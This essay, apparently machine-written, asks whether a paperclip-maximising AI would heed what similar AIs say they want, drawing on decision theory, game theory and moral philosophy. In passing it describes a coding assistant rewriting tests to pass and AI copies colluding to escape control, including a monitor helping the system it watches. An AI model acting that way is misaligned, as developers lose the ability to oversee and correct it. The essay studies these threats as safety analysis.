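# Would a Goal-Directed AI Be Indifferent to What Similar AIs Say They Want?

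## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent with given goals should choose, and game theory does the same for several agents whose choices affect one another. Researchers in advanced AI safety use both to ask how one AI system would treat another. A small part of that problem concerns an AI that cares about only one thing, such as the number of paperclips in the world. If another AI with much the same goal says what it wants, does the first AI have any reason to take the statement into account, or would it be indifferent?

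The question came up in nearly these words in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *How best to show dying is bad* asked for help in an argument with his father, who held that not wanting to die is an irrational leftover of evolution. A user called Clippy answered in character as a machine that exists to increase the number of paperclips. Clippy compared the father to a fellow machine (a "clippy", in the thread's usage) that wished to give up making paperclips for good. Clippy wrote that if humans find it troubling and strange when one of them wants to die, its own position towards such a machine is not much different.

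Another user, TheOtherDave, replied that it would be presumptuous to conclude that Clippy finds anything troubling before Clippy has said so, and that he would have found the opposite report just as plausible. Clippy took this for a doubt about emotional words and explained that it uses them in a limited sense. Being worried about something means devoting significant cognitive resources to how to alter it. TheOtherDave answered that his point did not depend on human-like feelings. Without data, he found it equally plausible that Clippy might be "indifferent to the expressed preferences of other clippys".

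### Clippy's reply

Clippy asked why it would be indifferent to whether any being expresses a preference for more paperclips, let alone a being that speaks CLIP, the clippys' own language. TheOtherDave said that he was reporting his ignorance and had made no claim about what Clippy was like. Clippy thought TheOtherDave should be able to understand that it would prefer clippys to go on increasing the world's stock of paperclips. He should also understand that it would regard a clippy's statement about its values, made in CLIP, as "non-weak evidence" that the speaker holds them, and that it would find it unusual for a clippy not to want to make paperclips.

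Clippy presents all this as one thought, but it combines a goal with a separate claim about evidence. Clippy wants the total number of paperclips to rise, whoever makes them, which gives it a reason to care what other machines do. That goal alone doesn't give Clippy a reason to listen to them, because if their statements were unrelated to their behavior, Clippy could watch their output and ignore what they say. The claim about evidence supplies the reason to listen. If clippys mostly mean what they say in CLIP, a statement helps Clippy predict how many paperclips the speaker will make and plan accordingly.

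The remark about what is normal for a clippy explains why an exception would perplex Clippy. It also implies something Clippy does not mention, which is that Clippy learns almost nothing when another clippy says it wants more paperclips, because it already expected that. It learns more from a machine that says it wants something else. So Clippy has most reason to pay attention to other clippys' statements when it would least like what they say. Nothing in its reply shows that it cares about another machine's wishes for their own sake, since they matter to Clippy because they affect paperclips.

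TheOtherDave conceded that he could think of plausible theories of why a clippy would want these things, but he had little confidence in them. He had learned to trust his ideas about human preferences only after many years among a fairly wide variety of humans, and he had no comparable experience of any nonhuman mind. He had also warned that communication between different kinds of minds is tricky even when they share a language, because people assume that common words carry their common meanings. A machine that calls itself "troubled", for example, may have little in common with a troubled person.

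As a warning about vocabulary this seems right. It does less damage to the reasoning from Clippy's goal, which needs no theory of what goes on inside a clippy beyond a few structural facts: the machine has this goal, other machines can affect it, and their statements track their behaviour. Anything that fits the description and chooses well has a reason to pay attention, however strange it is in other ways. What TheOtherDave can still doubt is whether a particular machine fits the description, and here his caution bites, because he had learned of Clippy's goal from Clippy's own words. (There is also the awkward fact that Clippy was very probably a human playing a part, as a user called CronoDAS argued at some length. The exchange is a source of arguments and cases. It is no evidence about how machines behave.)

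### Where the paperclip maximiser comes from

The character was a joke about a thought experiment already familiar on the forum. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who later founded LessWrong, wrote on a mailing list about an AI that devotes pure intelligence to making endless paperclips. He has since explained that he meant tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. In his scenario, nobody asked for this goal, and the AI ended up with it because its makers could not control what it came to value.

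Both versions describe a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This includes an AI that takes a request too literally. Clippy told the thread that its makers were humans who wanted more paperclips, but a machine like that would still be misaligned if it melted down their cars to make them. Similarly, developers who want working software might reward a coding assistant in training for passing tests. If the assistant comes to pursue passing tests as a goal in itself, it may rewrite the tests and leave the software broken.

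### Goals, values and statements

A *single-minded optimiser* is an agent that always chooses the action it expects to advance one fixed goal the most. The standard imagined example is a paperclip maximiser. A route planner that ranks roads only by travel time is a roughly similar real-world case. It ignores scenery but gives considerable weight to drivers' reports of a traffic jam, because the reports help it estimate travel time. It does this without any concern for the drivers.

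"Expects" has a precise meaning here. An agent's *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and for a paperclip maximiser the simplest choice is the number of paperclips. The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is its utility. Suppose the machine has a tonne of steel, which its own press would certainly turn into 1 million paperclips. It could instead send the steel to a newer machine, which would make 3 million lighter paperclips if it is also a paperclip maximiser and none if it is not. If the chance that the newer machine is a paperclip maximiser is one quarter, sending the steel has an expected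 utility of 0.25 × 3 million, or 750,000. That is less than 1 million, so the machine keeps its steel. It would send the steel if the chance were above one third.

Philosophers call a thing *terminally* valuable to an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumentally* valuable if the agent values it only as a means to something else. Mowshowitz's answer to his father, which he quotes in the post, was about terminal values. He wants a pizza, and no fact about physics or parallel worlds makes that wish irrational. The money that pays for it has instrumental value. Survival can have either kind of value. One commenter in the thread held happiness as a terminal value and thought dying bad mainly because the dead cannot be happy. Another, called Perplexed, imagined an obsolete paperclip maximiser that values its survival only as a means to making paperclips. When it calculates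 that its parts would be more useful as raw material for newer machines, it hands over its knowledge and contracts and has itself dismantled.

An *expressed preference* is what an agent says it wants, which may differ from what it actually wants. Mowshowitz found it hard to tell how much his father believed what he was saying and how much he just wanted an argument. If CronoDAS was right, Clippy is an even clearer case, because a person with no special interest in paperclips was claiming to want nothing else. As proof of its sincerity, Clippy cited its agreement to pay another user 50,000 dollars in return for a vast quantity of paperclips fifty years later. TheOtherDave accepted that a willingness to spend such sums would be pretty strong evidence of a genuine paperclip maximiser, but CronoDAS doubted that the money would ever be paid.

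Even an unproven statement can change what an optimiser does. Suppose that, before the machine decides where to send the tonne of steel, its neighbour announces that it wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose also that a real paperclip maximiser is three times as likely to make this announcement as a machine of some other kind, a factor called the likelihood ratio. The odds that the neighbour is a paperclip maximiser rise from 1 to 3 to 3 to 3, which is a probability of one half. The expected utility of sending the steel doubles to 1.5 million, so the machine sends it. If both kinds of machine had been equally likely to make the announcement, the odds would not have changed and the machine would have kept the steel. The decision therefore depends on the likelihood ratio, and a neighbour that simply wants free steel has every reason to make the same announcement.

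### How to read a payoff table

In the example, only one machine had a choice to make. When two agents choose at once, and each result depends on both choices, game theorists write the possibilities in a *payoff table*. In Perplexed's story, the paperclip maximiser has a contract to send nickel to a thumbtack maximiser on a nearby asteroid in return for cobalt. Suppose one last exchange is due, nobody can enforce it, and each machine must decide whether to ship before it learns what the other has done.

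| | Thumbtack machine ships cobalt | Thumbtack machine keeps cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip machine ships nickel** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Paperclip machine keeps nickel** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paperclip machine picks the row and the thumbtack machine picks the column. The left number in each cell is the paperclip machine's payoff in millions of paperclips, and the right number is the thumbtack machine's payoff in millions of thumbtacks. If the paperclip machine ships and the thumbtack machine does not, the result is the top right cell, where the paperclip machine gets no paperclips and the thumbtack machine gets 5 million thumbtacks.

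Comparing the left-hand numbers within each column shows the paperclip machine's best choice. If the cobalt is on its way, keeping the nickel yields 5 and shipping it yields 3. If the cobalt is not coming, keeping yields 1 and shipping yields 0. The paperclip machine does better by keeping its nickel either way. Comparing the right-hand numbers within each row shows that the thumbtack machine likewise does better by keeping its cobalt. Both therefore keep their metal and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had shipped. Game theorists call this pattern the *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. They usually call the choices *cooperate* (here, ship) and *defect* (here, keep).

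The payoffs already include everything the agent cares about. If the paperclip machine valued honesty for its own sake, the payoffs would be different and it would be playing a different game. A promise to ship, sent by radio beforehand, doesn't change the payoffs, and a partner that can read the payoff table has no obvious reason to believe it.

### Why the answer matters

None of this could apply to any machine that existed in 2011. Companies now run AI agents, often many at once. These agents are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. They read one another's messages, divide up work and check one another's results. Very often they are copies of a single model, so if training gave the model a goal its developers did not intend, every copy is likely to have some version of it.

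Whether misaligned AI systems would join forces depends partly on how much weight each gives to what the others say. Suppose one copy tells another that it wants to escape its developers' control. If the listener gives the message no weight, each copy schemes alone and may get in the others' way. If the listener treats the message as a reason to help, the developers face a group of copies working together. The developers may also have assigned the listener to monitor the speaker. Using one AI system to monitor another is a common safety measure, and it works only if the monitor doesn't help the system it is watching against the developers.

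## The argument for indifference and the two things indifference can mean

TheOtherDave thought a clippy was as likely to be indifferent to what another clippy says it wants as not, but he gave no argument for indifference. Such an argument is easy to build from the definition of a single-minded optimiser. In this argument, the speaker is B, and the listener, A, is a paperclip maximiser that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible.

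1. A single-minded optimiser has reason to do only what advances its goal.
2. Its goal has no term for other agents' preferences.
3. So it has no reason to satisfy another agent's preference as such.
4. What another agent says it wants never changes which action best advances the goal.
5. So it is indifferent to expressed preferences.

Some moral philosophers reject step (1) because they think reason requires regard for what others want. If we grant step (1) for now, step (3) follows. Imagine two futures with the same number of paperclips, where B gets what it wants in only one of them. By (2), A's goal ranks these futures equally, so choosing the one where B gets what it wants does not advance that goal. By (1), A then has no reason to choose it. The words "as such" matter because A can still have a reason to bring about what B wants. If B wants more paperclips, A has such a reason, but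 it would have the same reason if B wanted nothing at all.

The move to (5) is less secure. Steps (1) to (3) concern what A aims at, and they leave open what A might learn from listening, as the route planner learns from drivers' reports. Step (4) is meant to rule this out, but it is a very strong claim, because it requires that in every choice A faces, the best action is the same whatever B says.

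### No weight and no effect

"A is indifferent to B's preference" can mean that the preference has no weight in A's goal. It can also mean that B's statement of it has no effect on A's action. If $n(o)$ is the number of paperclips in outcome $o$, A's utility is simply

$$U(o) = n(o)$$

which contains no term for B's preferences. A's best action without a message, and its best action after a message $m$, are

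$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o), \qquad a^*_m = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, m)\,U(o)$$

where "arg max" picks out the action with the highest expected utility. The function $U$ is the same in both expressions. The message changes only the probabilities, and that can be enough to make $a^*_m$ a different action from $a^*$.

If "indifferent" means "gives no weight", then (5) just repeats (3), and (4) is unnecessary. If it means "unaffected in action", then (5) is a new claim that depends entirely on (4). I think most of the argument's appeal comes from moving from the first meaning to the second without noticing. We naturally accept that a paperclip maximiser has no concern for B's wishes, and then picture it acting as though B had never spoken.

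In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, the legal philosopher David Enoch distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason, which helps locate the gap in the argument. Suppose you plan to tell a colleague exactly what you think of him, and a friend points out that the scene will sour the whole department. The friend has given you a reason in a purely epistemic way, by pointing out one you already had but had overlooked. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a reason to buy less by triggering your standing reason to save money. Someone who asks you to read a mediocre draft seems to do more than either, since you had no reason to read it until they asked. Enoch calls this *robust* reason-giving, though he suspects that it is a special kind of triggering. Step (3) denies B only this robust power over A, so B can still give A reasons in the way the friend and the grocer do.

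Human requests may also give reasons only by revealing information, an unpopular view that Weltman (2023) defends in *What Makes Requests Normative?* When I ask for the salt, you learn that I want it, and you would have had the same reason to pass it if you had found out some other way. If I ask for a book only because someone paid me five dollars to ask, and you overheard the deal, my request gives you no reason to hand it over. A treats B's statements in much the same way. The large difference is that Weltman's listener usually has some reason to give people what they want as soon as she knows what it is, whereas learning that B wants steel gives A no reason to act until A has worked out how it affects paperclip production.

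### Four routes from a statement to an action

What B wants often depends on what B knows, so a statement of preference can be *evidence about the world*. Suppose B also wants paperclips and says it would like the next factory to be on the north shore. B cares about the location only for the sake of paperclips, so it presumably expects a factory there to make more of them, perhaps because it has surveyed the ore. A can then learn something about the ore from B's preference alone. A can learn from the preferences of AIs with different goals too. If a thumbtack maximiser wants to move its machines out of a valley before spring, A should probably check whether the valley is likely to flood.

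A statement can also be *a forecast of what B will do*. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define a goal as a summary of what an entity is trying to achieve and point out that such summaries are useful for prediction. A driver who sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk infers that the person wants to cross, which is much more efficient than predicting their path from their leg movements. Similarly, if B says it wants the ore under a certain hill, A can expect B's diggers there and send its own somewhere else, whether or not it thinks B's plan is a good one.

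A may instead learn from B's statement what B would accept in exchange. In the nickel and cobalt trade from Perplexed's story, suppose A would give up to 30 tonnes of nickel for a shipment of cobalt. If B lets slip that it would accept 10, A can offer 10 and turn the other 20 into paperclips. A serves B's purpose only because doing so serves its own. The English economist Philip Wicksteed saw ordinary commerce the same way. In the passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on “non-tuism” in economic relations (1910)*, he describes people "mutually furthering each other's purposes because we are interested in our own". He called this "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you", and distinguished it from egoism. A trader may be buying medicine for an orphanage and still disregard the seller's purposes.

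Finally, a statement can be *a sign that A could or should change B*. If B says it wants to stop making paperclips, A learns that it is about to lose some output, and that repairing B, persuading it or melting it down might now yield more paperclips than leaving it alone. A milder statement, such as a doubt that paperclips are worth making, could show A that B is easy to sway in either direction. A has strong reason to pay attention to such statements, and they may lead it to act against B's wishes.

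### A worked example with steel

Changing the numbers in the earlier steel example shows how much an optimiser can gain by listening. A can turn its steel into 80 paperclips or give it to B, a more efficient machine. B will make 120 paperclips from the steel if it is a true paperclip maximiser and none otherwise. Before B speaks, A thinks there is a 0.6 probability that B is a true paperclip maximiser. Giving the steel away would therefore produce 0.6 × 120 = 72 paperclips on average, so A keeps it.

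Now B says that it wants paperclips. A true paperclip maximiser says this with probability 0.9, and a false one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{true} \mid m) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{0.66} \approx 0.82$$

Giving B the steel is now worth about 98 paperclips (0.82 × 120), so A gives it. A's goal has not changed, and B's wishes still have no weight in it.

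B's silence would also have been informative. A true paperclip maximiser stays silent with probability 0.1 and a false one with probability 0.7, so silence would have lowered the probability that B is a true one from 0.6 to about 0.18. Giving the steel would then have been worth about 21 paperclips, and A would have kept it with more confidence than before.

To find out what listening is worth, A has to average over what it might hear. B makes the statement with probability 0.66, which leads to about 98 paperclips on average, and stays silent with probability 0.34, which leads to 80:

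$$0.66 \times 98.2 + 0.34 \times 80 \approx 92$$

Without the message, A would have kept the steel and got 80 paperclips. Hearing B before choosing is therefore worth 12 paperclips to A, and A would give up any smaller number to hear it. A machine that could read B's goal directly would average 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 = 104, a gain of 24, so B's unproven statement provides half the gain that perfect knowledge would.

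Step (4) holds for some versions of this choice. If the steel were worth 100 paperclips in A's hands, A would keep it whatever B said, because even the favorable message raises the value of giving it away to only 98. If it were worth 15, A would give it away even to a silent B. But for any value between about 21 and 98, A's decision depends on what it hears. A would also keep the steel whatever it heard if false machines made the statement 80% of the time, as they might, since liars want steel too. The statement would then raise the probability only to about 0.63, short of the two thirds that A needs. So (4) can be true of a particular choice when the stakes are lopsided or the message is weak, but it is very unlikely to be true of every choice.

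### Good's theorem

The gain in the steel example is an instance of a general result. An agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and may expect to do better. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note in 1967, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The question arises because an estimate of a horse's chances based only on its jockey's name may be just as correct, relative to its own evidence, as an estimate based on everything you know about the race.

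Others had reached this result before him. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990) contains a proof that Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, never published. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who considered repeated bets.

The steel example illustrates the whole idea of the proof. Each entry below is A's expected number of paperclips from an action after hearing B or hearing nothing, multiplied by the probability of that case.

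| | A keeps the steel | A gives the steel to B |
|---|---|---|
| **B says it wants paperclips** | 52.8 | 64.8 |
| **B stays silent** | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| **Total** | 80 | 72 |

If A can't hear B, it has to pick a column and take the total at the bottom, so the best it can do is 80. If it can hear B, it can pick the larger number in each row, which gives 64.8 + 27.2 = 92. The sum of the row-by-row maximums can't be smaller than the best column total, because A could always choose the same column in every row. In symbols, if $f(a,m)$ is the entry for action $a$ and message $m$,

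$$\sum_m \max_a f(a,m) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_m f(a,m)$$

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that can give each state the tax regime that maximises that state's income will do at least as well as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country.

The two sides are equal only if some single action is best after every possible message, which is what step (4) asserts for any one choice. So when (4) fails for a given choice, a paperclip maximiser does better on average by listening, and if asking uses no resources, it has a reason to ask. But with probability 0.12, A will hear the right words from a false machine, hand over the steel and get nothing, when it would have had 80 paperclips if it hadn't listened.

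Good's proof also assumes that the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, that it then chooses the best action according to its new beliefs, and that making the observation doesn't itself change how well the actions turn out. The online essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple case where the last assumption fails. If you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you would enjoy the novel more as long as you don't know who did it, you would be right to refuse a free plot summary. This case doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, because it doesn't value suspense.

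Ahmed and Salow's own case is harder to dismiss. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so you bet on an even number and lose. Likewise, when it points at an even number, you bet on odd and lose. If you know this in advance, you should refuse to look before betting. This happens because you can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave you. If you knew that, you could work out where the hand was. I doubt this often applies to messages between machines, since A can usually read back the exact words B sent.

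The more serious limit is that the theorem is about a lone decision-maker. In the steel example, B speaks with fixed probabilities and takes no account of how A will react, so A can treat B's statements much like readings from a weather instrument. If the other party adjusts to the fact that A is listening, information can leave A worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two manufacturers who each decide how much of the same product to make. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total number of units made. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one goes first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units. The follower's best reply is to make 3, which earns it 9. Ignoring what it saw and making 4 anyway would earn it only 8. The follower would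 do better if it couldn't see the leader's choice and the leader knew that.

This is not an isolated case. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) constructs games in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. *Positive value of information in games*, by the same economists, finds that everyone gains from more information in games with just one combination of payoffs that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. Two machines that both want the world's total of paperclips to be as high as possible are in roughly this position, because whatever is best for one is best for the other. They still have to settle on the same plan, and the 1997 paper includes coordination games in which information does harm, but listening to each other is much less risky for them than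 for two rival manufacturers.

### Agents whose goal is someone else's preference

Step (2) is true of paperclip maximisers, but the definition of a single-minded optimiser doesn't require it, and some researchers deliberately design agents for which it is false. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. A parameter $\theta$ fixes what the human wants, and only the human knows its value. The robot is as single-minded as Clippy, so step (1) still applies to it. But its one fixed goal is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, so step (3) no longer follows.

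The robot's goal contains what the human wants, but the robot does not take on the human's desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that sees people reaching for coffee in the morning should learn that they want coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The robot also does not obey every statement, because what the human says may differ from what the human wants. King Midas said that he wanted everything he touched to turn to gold, and a good assistant would have doubted it. Like A, this robot treats a statement as evidence, but unlike A, it values what the human wants as an end in itself.

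In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees only the human's action, not the human's preference, and has to choose a response. This gives the human a reason to choose actions that are easy to interpret. One example in the 2016 paper involves paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$.

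Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If the human were working alone, making two paperclips would be the best choice, because they are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that interprets two paperclips as a clear preference will make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that the human values both almost equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each loses the human 0.04 at first, but it conveys the preference more accurately and raises the total by more than 3.

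Early work on assistance games dealt with about ten possible goals at most. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the method to an environment with roughly $10^{400}$. But building the human's preference into the goal doesn't guarantee that the human can influence the result. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point, adding a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, while for the other shape a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. A robot that interprets moves literally assumes that the person is building as if alone. If it starts out giving the desired shape a probability of $b$, then seeing a block at the side can raise that to at most

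$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

however competent it takes the person to be. Starting from 0.2, the probability rises only to one third. The robot still thinks the other shape more likely, so it puts the next block on top and completes the wrong one. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the wrong shape. For any starting probability below one third, nothing the person does at that point can prevent it.

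Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to consider how it will interpret their moves. A single block at the side is then enough to show which shape the person wants, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. Their literal robot is almost the reverse of the paperclip maximiser in the steel example. It gives the person's preference full weight, but the person still can't get the right shape from it, whereas B can get a load of steel from the maximiser even though B's preference has no weight there.

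## Whether reason itself requires regard for what others want

The argument for indifference begins with the claim that a single-minded optimiser has reason to do only what advances its goal. If that claim is false, another agent's wishes could give A a reason to act even when they don't affect the number of paperclips. The claim has a long history. David Hume wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives the modern version, that there is a reason for someone to do something only if she has a desire that doing it would serve. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of reasons, though they disagree about whether Hume held it.

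Bernard Williams (1979) gave a more careful account in *Internal and external reasons*. An agent's *motivational set* contains its desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation, and an *internal* reason depends on both something in that set and the facts. If you want a gin and tonic and mistake a bottle of petrol for gin, you may think you have a reason to mix it with tonic, but you don't. You can also have a reason without knowing it. If B really would make more paperclips from A's steel, A has a reason to hand over the steel even before B says anything.

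An *external* reason would apply to an agent whatever his or her motives. Williams took his example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If he came to believe his family, he would acquire a new motive, and for the family to be right, he would have to acquire it by reasoning correctly. But Williams held that deliberation has to start from some motive the agent already has. Owen could therefore reason his way to the new motive only if one of his existing motives led to it, and in that case the reason would have been internal all along. Williams found it very plausible that all claims about external reasons are false.

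A paperclip maximiser would be harder to persuade than Owen. He has many loosely connected motives, and a clever uncle might find one to appeal to. The maximiser has only one motive, so any argument meant to persuade it has to be about the effect on paperclips.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* (2012) supports the claim less directly. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Since this is a claim about which minds are possible, someone could accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser might exist and still insist that it ignores reasons it has. The thesis matters here because philosophers who think that reason requires regard for others often expect a good enough reasoner to come to show that regard.

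### Seeing oneself as one among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that a person who recognises only reasons tied to himself in effect denies that other people are real. In *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), Korsgaard explains the central idea with the case of a stranger who is tormenting you.

1. You resent what he is doing as well as disliking it, because you think he has a reason to stop, namely that you don't like it.
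2. To him, you are just some person or other.
3. So you think your reason has force for him simply because it is a person's reason.
4. Other people are as real as you are, so their reasons must have the same force for you.

Nicholas Sturgeon attacked Nagel's detailed argument in 1974, and Nagel gave it up. *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas 2026) retraces the objection. Nagel thought that a purely personal reason loses its power to motivate when you consider it from an impersonal standpoint, without using your knowledge of which person you are. Sturgeon imagined a baseball player who believes that the runner on first base has a reason to steal second. The belief can move him if he knows that he is the runner, but not if he may not use that knowledge. But on the account of motivation that Nagel needed, no other belief he could form from that standpoint would move him either, including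 beliefs about the impersonal reasons Nagel was defending. Nagel later accepted that some reasons are personal. Someone's wish to climb Kilimanjaro can give him a good reason to climb it without giving anyone else a reason to help.

Thomas tries to save Nagel's conclusion. He imagines an observer who knows every fact about everyone, including how it feels to be each of them, and who controls what they all do. This observer has no reason to put Anna's happiness above her neighbour's. If the observer then wakes up as Anna, it learns nothing new, since it already knew how it feels to be Anna. Thomas concludes that "this happiness is mine" can't give Anna a reason to put herself first.

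A paperclip maximiser could agree with all of this, because Nagel and Thomas are arguing with someone who puts himself first, and the maximiser's goal isn't about itself. Thomas gives his observer no values to begin with, and he allows that one could supply impersonal values other than the roughly utilitarian ones his story suggests, and "more paperclips" would be one of these.

Nagel's argument was also meant to show that a thumbtack maximiser's reasons have force for A. A can reject the first premise, because it doesn't think anyone has a reason to make paperclips just because A wants them. Suppose an engineer offers to reprogram A to want staples and then give it more staples than it could want. A would refuse, because its later self would make fewer paperclips. If A valued getting whatever it happened to want, it would accept. So A gives no weight to its own wants as such, and it can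 consistently give none to anyone else's.

### What an agent commits itself to by acting

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), started from something that A can't disown, which is that it acts.

1. Whoever acts has a purpose and regards that purpose as good.
2. No one can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
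3. So every agent must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
4. The ground of this claim is simply that it is an agent with purposes.
5. So it must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

The usual objection is to the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and tries to keep it. She knows that her opponent needs his queen for the same reason, and she still takes it when she can. A can hold that there will be more paperclips if nobody interferes with it, and accept that a thumbtack maximiser can say the same about thumbtacks. Gewirth replied that an agent who claims no right must accept that others may interfere, which contradicts its view that it must have its freedom. But "others may interfere" means that some set of rules permits interference. An agent that recognises no such rules can predict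 and prevent interference without any view about whether it is permitted.

Even if A did claim a right, it could dispute what that right is based on. It might claim freedom because it makes paperclips, and grant the same freedom to anything that makes as many. Gewirth's answer was that A would then have to admit it would have no right to freedom if it made no paperclips, which he thought no agent could accept. But the obsolete machine in Perplexed's story readily accepts this and arranges its own dismantling.

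In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard derives the commitment from the act of valuing. She argues that a reflective agent must decide whether a desire is a reason before acting on it. On her account, what the agent endorses on reflection is valuable because the agent endorses it. The agent must therefore value its own capacity to set ends, since otherwise nothing it chose would have value. Other agents have the same capacity, and Korsgaard also thinks that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. She concludes that the agent must value this capacity in anyone who has it.

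For a paperclip maximiser, the weak point in the argument is the claim that its endorsement of paperclips makes them valuable. In her 1993 paper, Korsgaard describes and rejects an alternative she calls Objective Realism. On this view, a value gives everyone reasons and would exist even if nobody could respond to it. An agent that thought of paperclips this way would have no reason to look for a capacity that made them valuable. It might be wrong about the nature of value, but A can make paperclips without any belief about that.

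Korsgaard could answer that something that never asks whether its desires are reasons is not really an agent. In 2006, Enoch replied to arguments of this kind with the idea of a "shmagent", which does everything an agent does except take on the commitments that supposedly come with agency. If A is a shmagent, someone still has to show why it should want to be an agent. A would want this only if becoming an agent led to more paperclips, and Korsgaard gives no reason to expect that.

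### Knowing what another agent wants

Of these philosophers, R. M. Hare is the most relevant to whether to listen to others, because in his theory knowing what they want changes the agent. He gave the argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

1. Someone who says that a person ought to be treated in a certain way must say the same about every exactly similar case, including one in which she is that person.
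2. To know fully how much another person wants something, she must come to want it equally strongly for the case in which she stands in that person's place, with that person's wants.
3. So she has to weigh everyone's preferences as if they were all her own.

The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* illustrates Hare's method with a judge and a criminal who would rather not go to jail. The judge must ask whether she could accept his release if she were one of the people he would go on to rob. If the preferences of his likely victims outweigh his, the judge sends him to jail. The article also describes the fanatic, who gave Hare the most trouble because she accepts a principle of persecution even if she would be the one to suffer.

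A paperclip maximiser is a nearly pure fanatic in Hare's sense. Even when it imagines being a thumbtack machine that wants to survive, it wants others to melt that machine down if this would produce more paperclips. It could also avoid the argument by making no judgements about what anyone ought to do. Hare accepted that such an amoralist is not inconsistent.

Hare's second premise would matter more for AI if it were true, since a machine that learned enough about other agents could hardly avoid acquiring their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says posterity is unlikely to accept the theory as logically valid. It seems that A could know how strongly B wants to survive, and what B will do about it, without having any wish of its own. Even if A did acquire the matching preference, it would be about what happens if A is in B's place, and A could ignore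 it unless A already cared about treating similar cases alike.

### Whether suffering would move a paperclip maximiser

Perhaps there is another kind of knowledge, which no one can have without being moved by it. David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, defended this idea on LessWrong in 2013 in response to the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and a user called crazy88. The *FAQ* uses a woman named Jane, who chooses a hamburger, as an example of rational choice. In comments later collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce wrote that Jane is irrational because she has discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. In his view, she feels her own craving but not the cow's terror, so she mistakes a limit on what she knows for a fact about what matters. Pearce thought that evolution had built this illusion into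 all of us.

Another user replied that someone who puts her own preferences first is at most a bastard, not irrational. Pearce asked whether a person who steals from her own pension fund is an even bigger bastard, or irrational. She can't feel what she will want when she is old, just as Jane can't feel what the cow wants. This is a good argument against people who think reason requires them to care about their own future, but not against A, which would spend everything it had saved for its future if that bought more paperclips.

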